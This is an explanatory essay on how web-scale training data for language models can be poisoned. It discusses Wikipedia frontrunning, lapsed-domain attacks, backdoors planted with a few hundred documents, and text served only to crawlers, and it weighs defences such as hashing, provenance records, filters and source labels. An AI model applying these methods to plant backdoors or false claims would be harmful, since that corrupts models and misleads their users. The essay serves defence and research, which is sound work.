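Wikipedia has a different weakness. It forbids crawling of the live site and instead publishes a complete copy twice a month, which developers use for training. Wikipedia copies its articles on a predictable schedule, so an attacker could change one just before it is copied, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning. Editors remove most vandalism quickly, but the change would stay in that copy permanently.

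"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimated from records of past edits, without making any new ones, that an attacker could get changes into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. Of the 35 other languages it examined, 22 were easier to poison than English, with estimates of up to 25.3%. This is worrying because training data in other languages often relies more heavily on Wikipedia.

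The team assumed in its estimates that Wikipedia wouldn't block the attacker, and it expects bans and edit limits to prevent anything on this scale. At a success rate of 6.5%, getting 250 poisoned articles into a snapshot would take about 3,800 edits in roughly a day, which editors would surely notice. Poisoning a single article about an obscure port would take about 15 on average.

### What hashes and delays cost

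A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing one letter or pixel produces a different code. If a dataset's makers publish a hash with every link, the user's software can recalculate the hash after downloading and throw out any file that doesn't match. This stops split-view poisoning, as long as the published hashes are genuine.

Rejecting every image that doesn't match its original hash throws out a lot of harmless data, since websites often resize or recompress their pictures. Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset from 2018, began with 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who checked strictly would be left with a third of the original dataset, all to prevent an attack that nobody has yet found in use. Looser perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can make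 a poisoned image that passes.

By the 2024 version of the paper, six datasets, including LAION-400M, had published hashes, and the most popular download program could check them, though checking is optional. Three datasets that appeared after the paper's first version had no hashes.

Reviewers for the conference that accepted the paper objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset released in the past decade lacks these checks. The reviewers were right that the paper exposes no flaw in hashing. But people rarely use hashing, partly because it shrinks their datasets, so it doesn't protect many models.

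For Wikipedia, the team suggests copying the articles in random order over 24 hours. An attacker would then have to keep a bad edit in place all day to be sure of success. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to remove one, so the share of articles protected from a single, randomly timed edit would be:

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. A day's delay should hardly matter to a developer whose next model is months away. Both defences work less well for articles that few people watch and for languages with few moderators. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues do not report any change to the snapshots.

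A hash shows only that a text has not changed since it was hashed. If a librarian had hashed the *Patriot* letter about AIDS in 1983, the hash would prove today that it is the same false letter. If a curator hashes the sailing blog while the stranger's comment is on it, the copy with the comment will always pass the check, but the live page will fail it once the blogger deletes the comment.

### Who controlled the page?

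Attackers can still use lapsed domain names to poison text. The new owner of a domain can publish anything there, and the next crawl will copy it from an address that may have had a good reputation for years. Carlini and colleagues note that attackers already buy lapsed domains to exploit this remaining trust, including some that once belonged to banks.

They also checked whether anyone had already poisoned image datasets this way by searching for sites where both the images and the owner appeared to have changed. In Conceptual Captions 3M, they found three candidates. One belonged to a speculator who served an advertisement in response to every request. The other two still belonged to their original owners, who had let the registration lapse. In LAION-400M, up to 183 million images had changed, but the team found nothing malicious in the few thousand sites it sampled.

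A change of content alone is therefore almost no evidence of an attack, but looking only at sites that also changed ownership leaves few enough cases for a person to check. The team had no real attack to find, so it could not show that the method would catch one. It also had saved images, or numerical summaries of them, for comparison, whereas a curator who sees a site for the first time has no earlier version.

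Curators could use several other signs of who is behind a site:

| Check | Coverage | Typical mistake | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the website name | Nearly every site | Suspects every honest new site | Old names are for sale |
| Change of ownership | Many sites, though registers often hide the owner's name | Mistakes a late renewal for a sale | Misses a sale that leaves the registration unchanged |
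| Shared hosting | Nearly every site | Links strangers who use the same hosting company | Owners can spread their sites around |
| Lists of propaganda sites | Only exposed sites | Few, if investigators were careful | New sites appear faster than lists grow |
| Commercial reliability ratings | Mostly news sites | One score for a very mixed site | Misses text on unrated sites |

The first three are best for deciding where to look. A rule against new sites would have flagged the Hanover Institute and Northern Harbour News in their first weeks, but it would also have flagged every new local newspaper. Shared hosting is useful mainly for finding more sites in a network that somebody already suspects, as Viginum did.

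A list of propaganda sites is much more precise. If investigators have shown that an address belongs to the Pravda network, a curator has little reason to keep its pages. But propagandists and their readers copy text to sites that aren't on the list, so blocking the sites banned in the EU, as Tilde did, is not enough on its own.

Commercial ratings cover more sites and distinguish degrees of reliability. NewsGuard has rated thousands of news sites, whereas Common Crawl copies pages from tens of millions of sites of all kinds. The ratings probably cover a larger share of the text about politics than of the sites, because big news sites publish so much, but they don't help with sites like the sailing blog.

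People also disagree about who should decide which sources to trust. The EU's bans on Russian state media are political decisions by governments that support Ukraine, and a developer in India may not want to adopt them. Some American conservatives accuse NewsGuard of marking down right-wing outlets, while the company says it applies the same published criteria to everyone. An analyst can mention such a rating in a source descriptor and let the reader judge it, but when a curator uses one to delete sites, the model's users can't see which sites are missing or whose rating was used to remove them.

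Carlini and colleagues call any notion of which domains to trust on the open web "ad-hoc at best". That is a fair objection to ranking the whole web, but curators still have good reason to exclude the few hundred sites that investigators have already tied to a propaganda network. They could also use age, ownership and hosting together to choose sites for human review, starting with those that supply the most text.

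### Who wrote this part of the page?

Wikipedia keeps an unusually good record of authorship. Anyone can see which account made each edit and when, even if the person behind the account is unknown. A blog comment usually comes with a name that the commenter typed in, and text extraction may remove even that.

Graf and colleagues suggest three ways to deal with text from outsiders, but report no tests of them. Probably the most useful is to separate comments from the rest of the page, then delete them or filter them more strictly. A program should be able to find most comments, because 85% of the pages where the team detected them use WordPress, a popular program for running websites. The team already had to locate comments for its other tests.

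Deleting all comments would also remove a lot of good text, because the replies are often the most useful part of Reddit and technical forums. If a curator made an exception for forums, strangers could still get text into the training data through them. The method would also miss sponsored articles, guest posts and text that a hacker had added to the main page.

Graf and colleagues also propose marking down pages that let people post without an account. This is cruder because it lowers the score of the sailing enthusiast's own post, yet still lets the comment through if the page passes. Requiring an account is also a weak obstacle, since anyone with an email address can open one.

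Their remaining idea is to compare copies of the same page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier, though honest comments are also new at first. Carlini and colleagues are pessimistic about this kind of comparison because web pages change so freely that a change is little evidence of whether a page can be trusted.

The comparison could be more useful if the curator added a comment to the corpus only when it was still on the page in a crawl, say, three months later. By then, a moderator may have deleted it, just as Wikipedia's editors would clean up a snapshot held for a day. Researchers could test this cheaply with old crawls by measuring how much obvious spam disappears from one to the next. Waiting would not work on abandoned blogs, where nobody deletes anything. It might not work on the Varnholm comment either, because the false claim is polite and relevant, and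 the blogger may never have been to Varnholm and so may not notice the error.

### Rules for evidence that may go to court

Human rights investigators hold web material to a stricter standard, because a defence lawyer may challenge it years later. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) with the University of California, Berkeley, sets out what to save and how to preserve it. The key idea is a chain of custody, a dated record of everyone who has held an item and what they did with it.

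| What the protocol asks for | What happens in a typical crawl and its curation |
|---|---|
| The page's address | The crawl stores it |
| The page's source code | The crawl stores it, but text extraction discards it |
| A dated picture of the whole page | Common Crawl does not make one |
| Comments and details of the uploader, where relevant | Extraction may mix comments into the main text or drop them |
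| A hash, made at collection | Common Crawl stores one with each page |
| An untouched original, with separate working copies | The crawl can serve as the original if the developer keeps it or can download it again |
| A record of every change | Open developers publish their general methods, but seldom a history of each page |

The protocol's minimum for court evidence is the address, the source code and a picture of the page. A crawl therefore starts close to that standard, and provenance information is lost mostly later, during curation. A developer could avoid much of this loss by giving every document an identifier that leads back to the stored page. The identifiers would take up little space compared with the text.

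An investigator wants the earliest copy of a text, because it may show where the text came from. Dolma 3's deduplication favors the latest copy, which makes sense for training but discards the evidence of who published first. A curator could save the dates and addresses of the deleted copies without keeping their text.

Even the earliest copy may not be the original. OHCHR advises investigators to write "first copy found online" rather than "first copy online", since somebody may have deleted an earlier one or shared the item in private messages first. It also advises them to look at a source's other posts, funding and connections. For example, they can check whether the posts of someone who reports from a country suggest that he or she is there. A curator's program could do a simple version of this by collecting everything posted under one name, which would show whether the stranger had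 praised Varnholm on 40 blogs under that name.

Under the protocol, an unknown author is a nuisance but generally not a critical problem, because investigators can authenticate an item in other ways. For example, they can match the buildings in a video of an air strike to satellite pictures. This works for claims that somebody can check, but less well for a comment that recommends one port over another, where a reader would mainly want to know who employs the author.

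Investigators also assess whether an item is relevant and seems reliable before they collect it, partly to avoid gathering too much. A crawler collects pages before anyone assesses them, and usually nobody looks at them afterwards.

### What Western security agencies advise

The most detailed official advice on the subject is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It recommends using authoritative sources where possible, hashing stored data, and keeping a digitally signed log of where data came from and what has happened to it. People can add entries to the log but cannot alter old ones, so an employee who tampered with the data would leave a trace.

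The log begins when the developer collects a page, and the stranger's comment is already there by then. The agencies also recommend content credentials, which are signed records of a media file's origin and edits, attached to the file. They quote a warning that these records alone cannot show whether the content is true. RT could sign every article it publishes, but a valid signature would prove only that the article came from RT.

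The NSA and its partners say that a web crawl has no trusted curator to spot malicious edits and no vetted original to hash. They call judgements about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient" and advise developers to look for agreement between sites instead, for example by trusting a caption only if it appears with the same image on many sites.

Requiring agreement across several sites makes an attack more expensive, but a curator still has to judge domains, because sites that share an owner must be identified before their agreement is counted.

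The agencies also say that an organisation without the resources for proper checks should not use web-crawled data until some kind of "trust infrastructure" exists. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations, such as defence contractors and power companies. The advice is sensible for them because they can often train an existing model further on their own records. Taken literally, though, it would stop most small developers from pretraining a language model.

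Such organisations still depend on whoever built the original model. Under the guidance, they should seek a certificate that its training data contained no *known* compromised data. A developer that had never looked for poison could honestly sign this. Ideally, the agencies would like developers to provide test results for their filters as well, which would be far more informative. They don't prescribe a filtering method because they consider that impractical while research is still under way.

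The guidance also repeats the 6.5% figure for Wikipedia without the warning that bans and editing limits would probably prevent an attack on that scale. It suggests adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, but later results from Souly and colleagues count against this, at least for simple backdoors.

### What the EU makes developers disclose

Since 2 August 2025, EU law has required developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the summary includes the names of the developer's crawlers, when they collected data and a description of what they scraped. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the summary must also list the top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped. Smaller companies list the top 5%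 or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

The Commission expects this to help copyright holders in particular, but it could also help propaganda investigators. With a list of domains, DFRLab could look up the Pravda sites instead of testing what a model can recite. Most websites are small, so one with 40,000 pages in a crawl would probably be in a large developer's top 10% of domains, but it could easily be missing from a small developer's list of 1,000.

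Finding a Pravda site on the list would show that the developer had scraped it, but not how many of its pages remained after curation. A developer also needs to give only a general description of a private dataset obtained from a third party if the dataset is not publicly known and rights holders have not commercially licensed it to the developer.

The sailing blog is probably too small to be listed. If it were listed, the entry would give only the blog's address and wouldn't show that a stranger had written part of the page.

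## How do the two adversaries differ?

Provenance can help a curator identify who posted a text, but it doesn't show that person's aim. Security researchers begin with an adversary model, a description of what an opponent wants, knows and can do. A defence that stops one kind of opponent may be useless against another, so borrowing from intelligence work makes sense only where the two professions' opponents behave alike.

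A deceiver and a poisoner have a lot in common, especially when the planted text is a claim. The main difference is that a deceiver has to convince somebody, while a poisoner only has to get text into a training set.

| | The opponent an analyst expects | The opponent a curator faces |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A wrong decision, often at a particular time | A model that favours a claim, hides a backdoor or works badly |
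| Intended reader | An analyst and the decision-maker behind the analyst | A crawler and a training program, and for planted claims also the model's users |
| Knowledge of the target's methods | Published standards, plus whatever spies find out | Published filters, which anyone can run at home, but little about closed models |
| Feedback | Indirect, from how the target behaves | Direct, by questioning the chatbot, but only once the model is out |
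| Delay before any effect | Days to months | Months to a year or two |
| Volume | A few well-placed reports | A few hundred documents for a crude backdoor, an unknown number for a false claim |
| Success | The target acts on a false belief | The behaviour survives training and appears often enough to be useful |

### What the attacker wants, controls and knows

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a widely used classification of attacks on AI. The current version lists four goals for attacks on generative models (NIST, 2025). An attacker may want to stop people from getting useful output (availability), make the model produce output that serves the attacker (integrity), extract protected information (privacy), or get round the developer's restrictions (misuse). A planted claim attacks integrity, the gibberish backdoor attacks availability, and a backdoor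 that unlocks harmful answers enables misuse. An analyst's opponent mostly attacks integrity, because a deceiver gains more from a confident wrong judgement than from no judgement.

NIST also sorts attackers by what they control. An attacker with "training data control" can add or change some of the text a model is trained on, and one with "resource control" can change the documents the model uses when answering. By posting one comment, the stranger from Varnholm gains a little of both kinds of control.

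Backdoors usually require the attacker to control more. NIST, writing about models that classify rather than generate, calls them the only known attacks that need control of both the training data and the later input, which must contain the trigger. With the everyday trigger that Hu and colleagues tested, the attacker doesn't need to control the input because users supply the trigger themselves.

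Attackers range from "white-box", with full knowledge of the system, to "black-box", with almost none. The poisoning studies mostly assume an attacker who knows little. Hu and colleagues assume one who doesn't know the model's design, the rest of the training data or anything about post-training. Graf and colleagues assume an ordinary web user who can't choose which pages a crawler copies but can run published filters.

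The studies assume more access than a real attacker can count on. Hu and colleagues let their attacker add up to 0.1% of the corpus, which in their experiment meant 100 million tokens, or about 750 novels. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can rewrite a fixed number of training examples at will. Only Graf and colleagues' attacker has to get text past the filters. The training experiments therefore show what poison does once an attacker with little knowledge has placed it in the corpus. Real attackers may know more, but they have no guarantee of getting their text in.

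### A person to convince, or only a model to train

A deceiver's text has to convince a critical reader. Wirtz, in *Strategic Denial and Deception*, notes that deception often works better when the target seems to find the information by chance. A diplomat, an academic or a business traveller who "discovers" something by accident makes a convincing messenger. Deceivers spend much of their effort arranging such discoveries.

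A poisoner can skip all that, because the training program adjusts the weights the same way whether a text is plausible or absurd. The texts that Bouaziz and colleagues used to teach a model a secret were incoherent, and the model still learned from them.

Activists who want to spoil training data have gone further by serving faulty text only to crawlers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied a service called Poison Fountain, which generates faulty text and computer code on request. Participating website owners pass crawlers' requests on to it, while human visitors get the normal site. Three researchers checked 322 of the service's documents by hand and found errors in 68%, such as broken logic, misused programming functions and invented facts. A careful editor would catch many of these errors, but the text reaches crawlers without an editor reading it.

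The team then ran the service's code through a public code-curation pipeline, which accepted 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of real code. The pipeline checks the code's form but not whether it works.

Visitors can't see such text, so nobody complains about it and no moderator deletes it. A curator could look for it by fetching a sample of pages twice, once as a crawler and once as an ordinary browser, and comparing the two copies. The comparison wouldn't help with the Varnholm comment, which everyone can see.

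So far, very little of this material seems to have got through. In six monthly Common Crawl releases from 2026, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from three sites, only 14 of them from Poison Fountain. Most of the rest came from an endless maze of generated pages meant to waste crawlers' time. One page from that maze, captured in early 2025, ended up in FineWeb. The tools' developers ran all three sites, and the one independent Poison Fountain site that the team checked was not in Common Crawl. The team could search only for sites that people had disclosed on Reddit, and AI companies don't publish what their crawlers collect.

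The activists' errors also vary from one document to the next, so they don't all push a model towards the same claim. According to NIST, attacks that reduce a model's overall performance usually show up in ordinary performance tests, and simple ones may require poisoning a large share of the training data. These activists are therefore a smaller worry than a propagandist with one consistent message, at least at the present volume.

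Planted claims differ less from deception, because the model's users still have to believe them. But those users read the claim in the chatbot's fluent prose, usually without the signs that would have made an analyst suspicious, such as its origin in an anonymous comment under a blog post. The port at Varnholm would probably find it easier to mislead these users than to mislead the coastguard's analyst.

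### Poison with nothing false in it

An analyst can often resolve suspicions about a report by checking whether it is true, but that check may be useless against text planted to create a backdoor in a model.

This is because, according to a finding NIST cites, a backdoor is indistinguishable from patterns that occur naturally in the training data unless one makes some assumption about the attack. A lot of honest text also teaches a model to respond to a cue in a special way. After "Once upon a time" it continues with a fairy tale, and after "Dear Sir or Madam" with a formal letter. The prankster's link between "violet teaspoon" and leek soup is the same kind of pattern, except that somebody put it there on purpose, and the text may not show that.

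A detection method therefore has to rely on some assumption about the attacker. The study behind this finding assumed that the backdoor is the strongest pattern in the data and searched for the examples that produce that pattern. This assumption may be reasonable for a small set of labelled pictures, but in a web corpus, where thousands of stock phrases occur millions of times, a pattern from 250 documents is unlikely to be the strongest.

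An analyst would make more progress by looking for coordination instead of falsehood, and asking why several hundred unrelated pages all mention a violet teaspoon.

### What a published filter gives away

Guides to intelligence tradecraft, such as ODNI's sourcing rules, the Admiralty Code and Heuer's books, are public, and an opponent has surely read them. A deceiver can learn from them what questions an analyst will ask, but not how a particular analyst will answer them. The analyst may remember an odd detail from last year, or phone a harbour master to check a report.

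A published filter reveals much more, because it is a program. An attacker can run it on their own computer, test any number of drafts, and see exactly which ones it keeps. The results will be the same when the developer runs it.

Such practice made no significant difference to Graf and colleagues' test comments, but an attacker who owns the whole page can manipulate more than a comment. The team did not determine how far an attacker could exploit the published details.

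Secrecy is unreliable protection anyway. NIST says researchers have often tested defences against weak attacks, and stronger ones have broken them soon afterwards. It recommends testing every defence against someone who knows how it works. A curator can test a secret filter this way by showing a colleague how it works and asking them to beat it.

### Two billion pages, 250 of them poisoned

Suppose a monthly crawl has 2 billion pages, of which 250 are poisoned, and a curator has an excellent detector. It catches 99% of poisoned pages and wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean ones. The chance that a flagged page is really poisoned is:

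P(poisoned | flagged) = (0.99 × 250) / (0.99 × 250 + 0.001 × 2,000,000,000) ≈ 0.012%

The detector flags about 248 of the poisoned pages and 2 million clean ones, or roughly 8,000 false alarms for each real hit. Poisoned pages are so rare that even an accurate detector, with a tiny error rate on clean pages, flags far more clean pages than poisoned ones.

An analyst could do very well with the same detector. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 reports that reach a desk in a year are planted (another invented figure):

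| | Analyst's desk | Curator's crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,000 | 2 billion |
| Planted items | 20 | 250 |
| Planted items caught | about 20 | about 248 |
| Clean items flagged | about 1 | about 2 million |
| Chance that a flagged item is planted | 95% | 0.012% |

The analyst can investigate all 21 flagged reports by going back to each source and asking how they got their information. The curator would need about 33,000 hours, or 17 years of one person's work, to spend even a minute on each flagged page. A large AI company could afford that, but a minute isn't long enough to recognise a backdoor in a page that contains nothing false, and an hour per page would take a thousand years of work.

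But the curator can delete the flagged pages without investigating them. This removes 0.1% of the crawl, a small loss for a developer whose ordinary filters already discard most of it.

A curator can discard a page about leek soup without harm, because plenty of similar pages remain. An analyst has to be more careful about discarding a report, since it might have been the only warning of an attack.

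The curator can stop an attack without catching every poisoned document. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents installed the gibberish backdoor and 100 did not, so a detector that caught 60% of the 250, leaving 100, might have been enough. An attacker who expects the filter can plant more, but would need 25,000 documents to get 250 past a detector that catches 99%.

This argument has two weak points. First, false alarms may fall mostly on one subject, as Tilde's deletions did, or on one language. A detector that flags 0.1% of clean pages overall could still flag every page in a language that has only 2 million pages in the crawl. So a curator should calculate the false-alarm rate for each language and subject before deleting anything.

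The other weak point is that nobody has shown such a detector exists. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested two existing filters on poisoned post-training examples for three tasks. With false alarms limited to 5%, the one that looks for unusual wording caught 2.8% of the poison in one task and none in the other two. At 2.8% detection and 5% false alarms, a curator would delete 100 million clean pages from the crawl to remove seven of the 250 poisoned ones.

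That filter did worse than chance because it flagged text that was unpredictable to a language model, and the poisoned examples were more predictable than the clean ones. A curator could reverse the test and delete the most predictable text, but would have to know beforehand whether a given attacker's poison is more or less predictable than clean text. The exact rates also won't carry over to web pages.

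Language models can't yet replace human checkers either. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues asked six models to find the errors in Poison Fountain's documents, using the same instructions as the human checkers. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the human labels. The three human checkers scored 0.92 with one another.

Combining detectors would help if they made unrelated mistakes. A second detector with the same 0.1% false-alarm rate would then cut the 2 million wrongly flagged pages to 2,000, few enough for people to read. Real detectors share some mistakes, so the number would be higher.

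A curator who deletes flagged pages unread also misses the chance to learn who is planting text, whereas an analyst who spots a planted report learns what the opponent wants people to believe. Reading a random sample wouldn't help much, since 1,000 flagged pages would have only about a one-in-eight chance of including even one poisoned page. It would be better to group the flagged pages by shared wording or ownership and look at the largest groups.

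Keeping the deleted pages and the corpus also allows what NIST calls poison forensics. If a model misbehaves after release, investigators can trace the behaviour back to the training examples that caused it. The search is far easier by then because they know what they are looking for.

### Waiting a year to find out

Much military deception has to work by a certain date. Ukraine's "Kherson First" effort would have been worthless as corpus poisoning, because no model trained on it could have been released before the fighting had moved on. Poisoning suits aims that will still matter in a year or two, such as promoting one aircraft maker or spreading the belief that Varnholm is open every January. A propagandist who needs faster results would do better to target retrieval.

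A deceiver can adjust the story along the way, dropping whatever the target doubts. A poisoner can change web pages at any time but not the copies already saved in a crawl, and can't test the result until a model trained on those copies is available. The poisoner then gets clearer feedback than most spies do, but testing a backdoor means typing the trigger into the AI company's system, where the company may record it.

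The activists work without feedback. Poison Fountain's developer released 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026. In the Reddit threads that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues read, supporters and critics disagreed about whether such tools achieve anything. Of 43 threads with testable claims about the tools, 11 contained claims that the output gets past training-data filters, and 16 contained predictions that the filters would remove it.

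Attackers can still change some attacks after training. In the agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues built, the model only has to learn one fixed behavior, and the attacker can at any time replace the program that the agent downloads.

A poisoner also loses less by failing. An analyst who catches a source lying will suspect everything else from that source. A filter that drops a poisoned page as badly written doesn't penalize the attacker, who can try again in the next crawl. Partial success can also be enough. An agent backdoor that works half the time is still useful to an attacker with thousands of potential victims, whereas a general hiding one invasion needs the deception to work on that occasion.

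### One website, three audiences

In many real campaigns, the two adversaries are the same people. One article on a Pravda network site can mislead a reader in Warsaw, rise in search results and enter a training corpus. The site's owner can pursue all three aims because the last two take almost no extra effort.

Whether Pravda's owners were thinking of AI models doesn't affect whether its pages belong in a training corpus. A curator can therefore use the work of propaganda investigators without waiting for the long argument about the owners' intentions to be settled.

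Wirtz's point about accidental discovery also applies here. He adds that deception doesn't need its own channels, because ordinary media, academic exchanges and tourism can carry it. The Varnholm comment also relied on an existing channel. A stranger left it on a sailing enthusiast's post about harbours, and the crawler collected it along with the post.

Analysts' use of AI makes the two adversaries even more alike, because someone who wants to deceive an agency now has a reason to consider its language models as well as its staff.

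### How far the deception maxims carry over

The advice to reinforce what the target already believes applies fully to the person who reads a chatbot's answer, but only partly to the model. A model has no beliefs at the start of pretraining, and the poison's effect seems to depend on how much other text contradicts it. Yet with a large dose, Zhang, Rando and colleagues got models to favour even the claim that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. An experiment could test how much the advice matters for models by planting equal doses of claims that the other text supports and claims that it contradicts.

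The maxim about controlling the target's channels applies very well to training data, as data voids show. A backdoor is the extreme case because the attacker invents the trigger and therefore writes every text that mentions it.

Heuer observed that people prefer a few reports that agree to a larger number that partly conflict. That observation needs changing for AI training. Repeating one story soon stops adding to its effect on a person, or makes the person suspicious, but neither happens with a training program. Repetition therefore helps someone poisoning training data more than someone deceiving a human analyst.

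Like a hostile intelligence service, a propagandist who poisons web text needs feedback, but it comes after a long delay. A company whose product answers questions from the public can hardly hide what its model has learned, but it can keep secret which sites it has excluded. A propagandist who doesn't know a site is excluded may keep publishing there for years, and the curator can keep ignoring it.

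## Can doubtful sources be kept with a label and recalled later?

An intelligence agency can file a doubtful source's report with an F6 rating, and if the source later turns out to be a liar, it can withdraw everything he said. A curator usually has a cruder choice between adding a page to the corpus and leaving it out.

Researchers have tried both labelling sources for language models and recalling them, which means removing their influence after training. A model can learn to give some sources more weight than others, but the effect is weak, and a plain warning that a document is false mostly fails to stop the model from learning its claims. Recall is harder still, because the only dependable way to remove a source is to retrain the model without it.

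### Can a model learn which sources to trust?

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn which sources are reliable from the data alone. They gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two kinds of text. The first kind stated whom an alias stood for and opened with one of two random strings, each representing a source. The second kind consisted of questions and answers about the aliases. The answers always matched the reliable source's statements and never matched the unreliable source's.

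The team then trained the same model on statements about new aliases, without questions and answers to check them against. The model learned more from the source that had been right before. The difference was small but held up over 20 runs. It grew with model size and first became noticeable at a billion parameters.

Any grade based on past accuracy can lend credibility to a usually reliable source's false statements, and that happened here too. In one variation, the good source was right 95% of the time instead of always. The model then absorbed that source's false statements more than the bad source's true ones, although it had also trained on answers that contradicted the false statements. Northern Harbour News, with its three winters of correct ice bulletins, would earn a high grade under such a system.

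When the team asked directly whom the new aliases stood for, the model did better on statements marked with a third string, which was new to it, than on those from the good source. The researchers could not explain this, and the good source did better when they ran both stages of training together. If the result held more widely, a propagandist could escape a bad record just by moving to a new web address.

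The bad source in this experiment was always wrong, but a sensible liar would sometimes tell the truth. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not test a source that lied selectively, but they warn that plentiful, seemingly consistent material, such as conspiracy theories, could easily poison a model.

### Web addresses as labels

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, labelled real web pages by putting the site's address above the text for the first 90% of pretraining. They left the address off for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens scored as well on average as an ordinary one trained on 240 billion.

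The addresses still affected the model after training. On a common-sense test, it scored 7.3 points higher when each question was preceded by the address of a trivia site than when it was preceded by the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. The weights therefore hold some information about sources, and a prompt can retrieve it.

That information may have little to do with reputation, though. When the team replaced every address with a random string, the average score stayed the same, so the model seems to benefit from being told which pages belong together. The tests covered general knowledge and reasoning, and none involved a deliberately deceptive site.

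Labeling a source with a simple reliability grade might help less than labeling it with its web address. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed labels speed up pretraining but coarse ones make no noticeable difference, and the Admiralty Code's six letters would be very coarse. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which used artificial languages, found that labels improved results on tasks with long prompts but not on those with short ones, and a question like "Is Varnholm open in January?" is short. But both studies measured how well models learn, not whether they repeat a planted claim.

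A label made of ordinary text is also easy to forge, since a commenter can type a respectable web address. *Steerable by Design* (2026) points out that when a model has to infer the source from the text, whoever writes the text controls the inference. A few sentences in the style of Reddit could be enough to make the model continue as if it were on Reddit. The paper proposes supplying the label through a separate input. A simpler fix would be to reserve a special token for labels and delete it wherever it appears in a crawled page.

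*Safety Pretraining* (2025) uses a special token to mark harmful passages during pretraining. When the finished model writes an answer, the software steers it away from wording likely to lead to that token. A developer could try the same with propaganda, but only with pages somebody had already recognised as propaganda.

### Documents marked as false

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested an explicit warning label. They taught a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 24 false facts, one at a time, with 40,000 machine-written documents for each. In some runs, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. With the notice, the model was less likely to answer as though an absurd claim, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, were true. For more plausible claims, the notice made little or no difference,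 even when a longer version listed exactly which parts were false.

The model could understand the notice. When the researchers showed it the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, it easily identified them as false, but it didn't apply that ability during training. Replacing the famous people and institutions named in the documents with invented ones, or naming none, made no difference either.

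In the study, belief in a false claim typically appeared after training on roughly 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. The training run was short, concentrated and done on a finished chatbot, so the result doesn't settle how many documents a propagandist would need to scatter through a pretraining corpus.

Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, repeated the test with a smaller model and documents from a study by Mayne and colleagues, who call the effect "negation neglect". One set claims that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Penman also tried a different kind of label. He trained an extra network to alter the adjustments that documents make to the weights, so that the model learns the claim and the fact that it is fiction together. The figures show how often the finished model treated the planted claims as false:

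| Training | Sheeran's medal | An invented dentist | 24 invented novelists | 50 other inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without a warning | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents marked as false | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| No warning, but altered adjustments | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |

A second version of the network taught the model who had planted the text. When the model rejected claims about the dentist, it identified them 79% of the time, and it never did so when answering neutral questions. This is the closest anyone has come to keeping a source grade attached to a claim inside a model.

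This is still far from pretraining. Penman used one model with eight billion parameters and trained only a small add-on to its weights. The label also failed to stick when the adjustments were smaller than those the extra network had been trained on. Labels would be most useful for doubtful documents, since a curator can simply delete a document already known to be false. But an "unconfirmed" label would presumably have even less effect on a model than a "false" one.

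Labelling might also keep a model from repeating a doubtful claim unless the label appears in the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a model on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a tag stating the relevant fact. They mixed in ordinary instructions without a tag to keep the model's other answers unchanged. The model kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, while models trained on a single false fact without a tag lost that ability. But the team wanted a model that believes any claim in the tag, and it worked with finished models instead of pretraining new ones. It is unknown whether tagging a doubtful website's text during pretraining would keep a model from repeating the site's claims when the tag is absent.

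Naming the source in the prompt may not help much either. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models claims with named sources and found that they did not change their answers more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones. The source's popularity had slightly more influence than its reliability, though both effects were tiny. Newer and larger models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at weighing sources.

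### Curveball

In 1999 an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, asked for asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. The Germans would not let the Americans question him but passed on what he said, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) circulated almost 100 reports based on it between January 2000 and September 2001.

A presidential commission examined the case in its 2005 report on American intelligence about weapons of mass destruction. It found that the October 2002 national estimate relied almost entirely on Curveball for its judgement that Iraq had such mobile plants. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the UN Security Council in February 2003, six weeks before the invasion.

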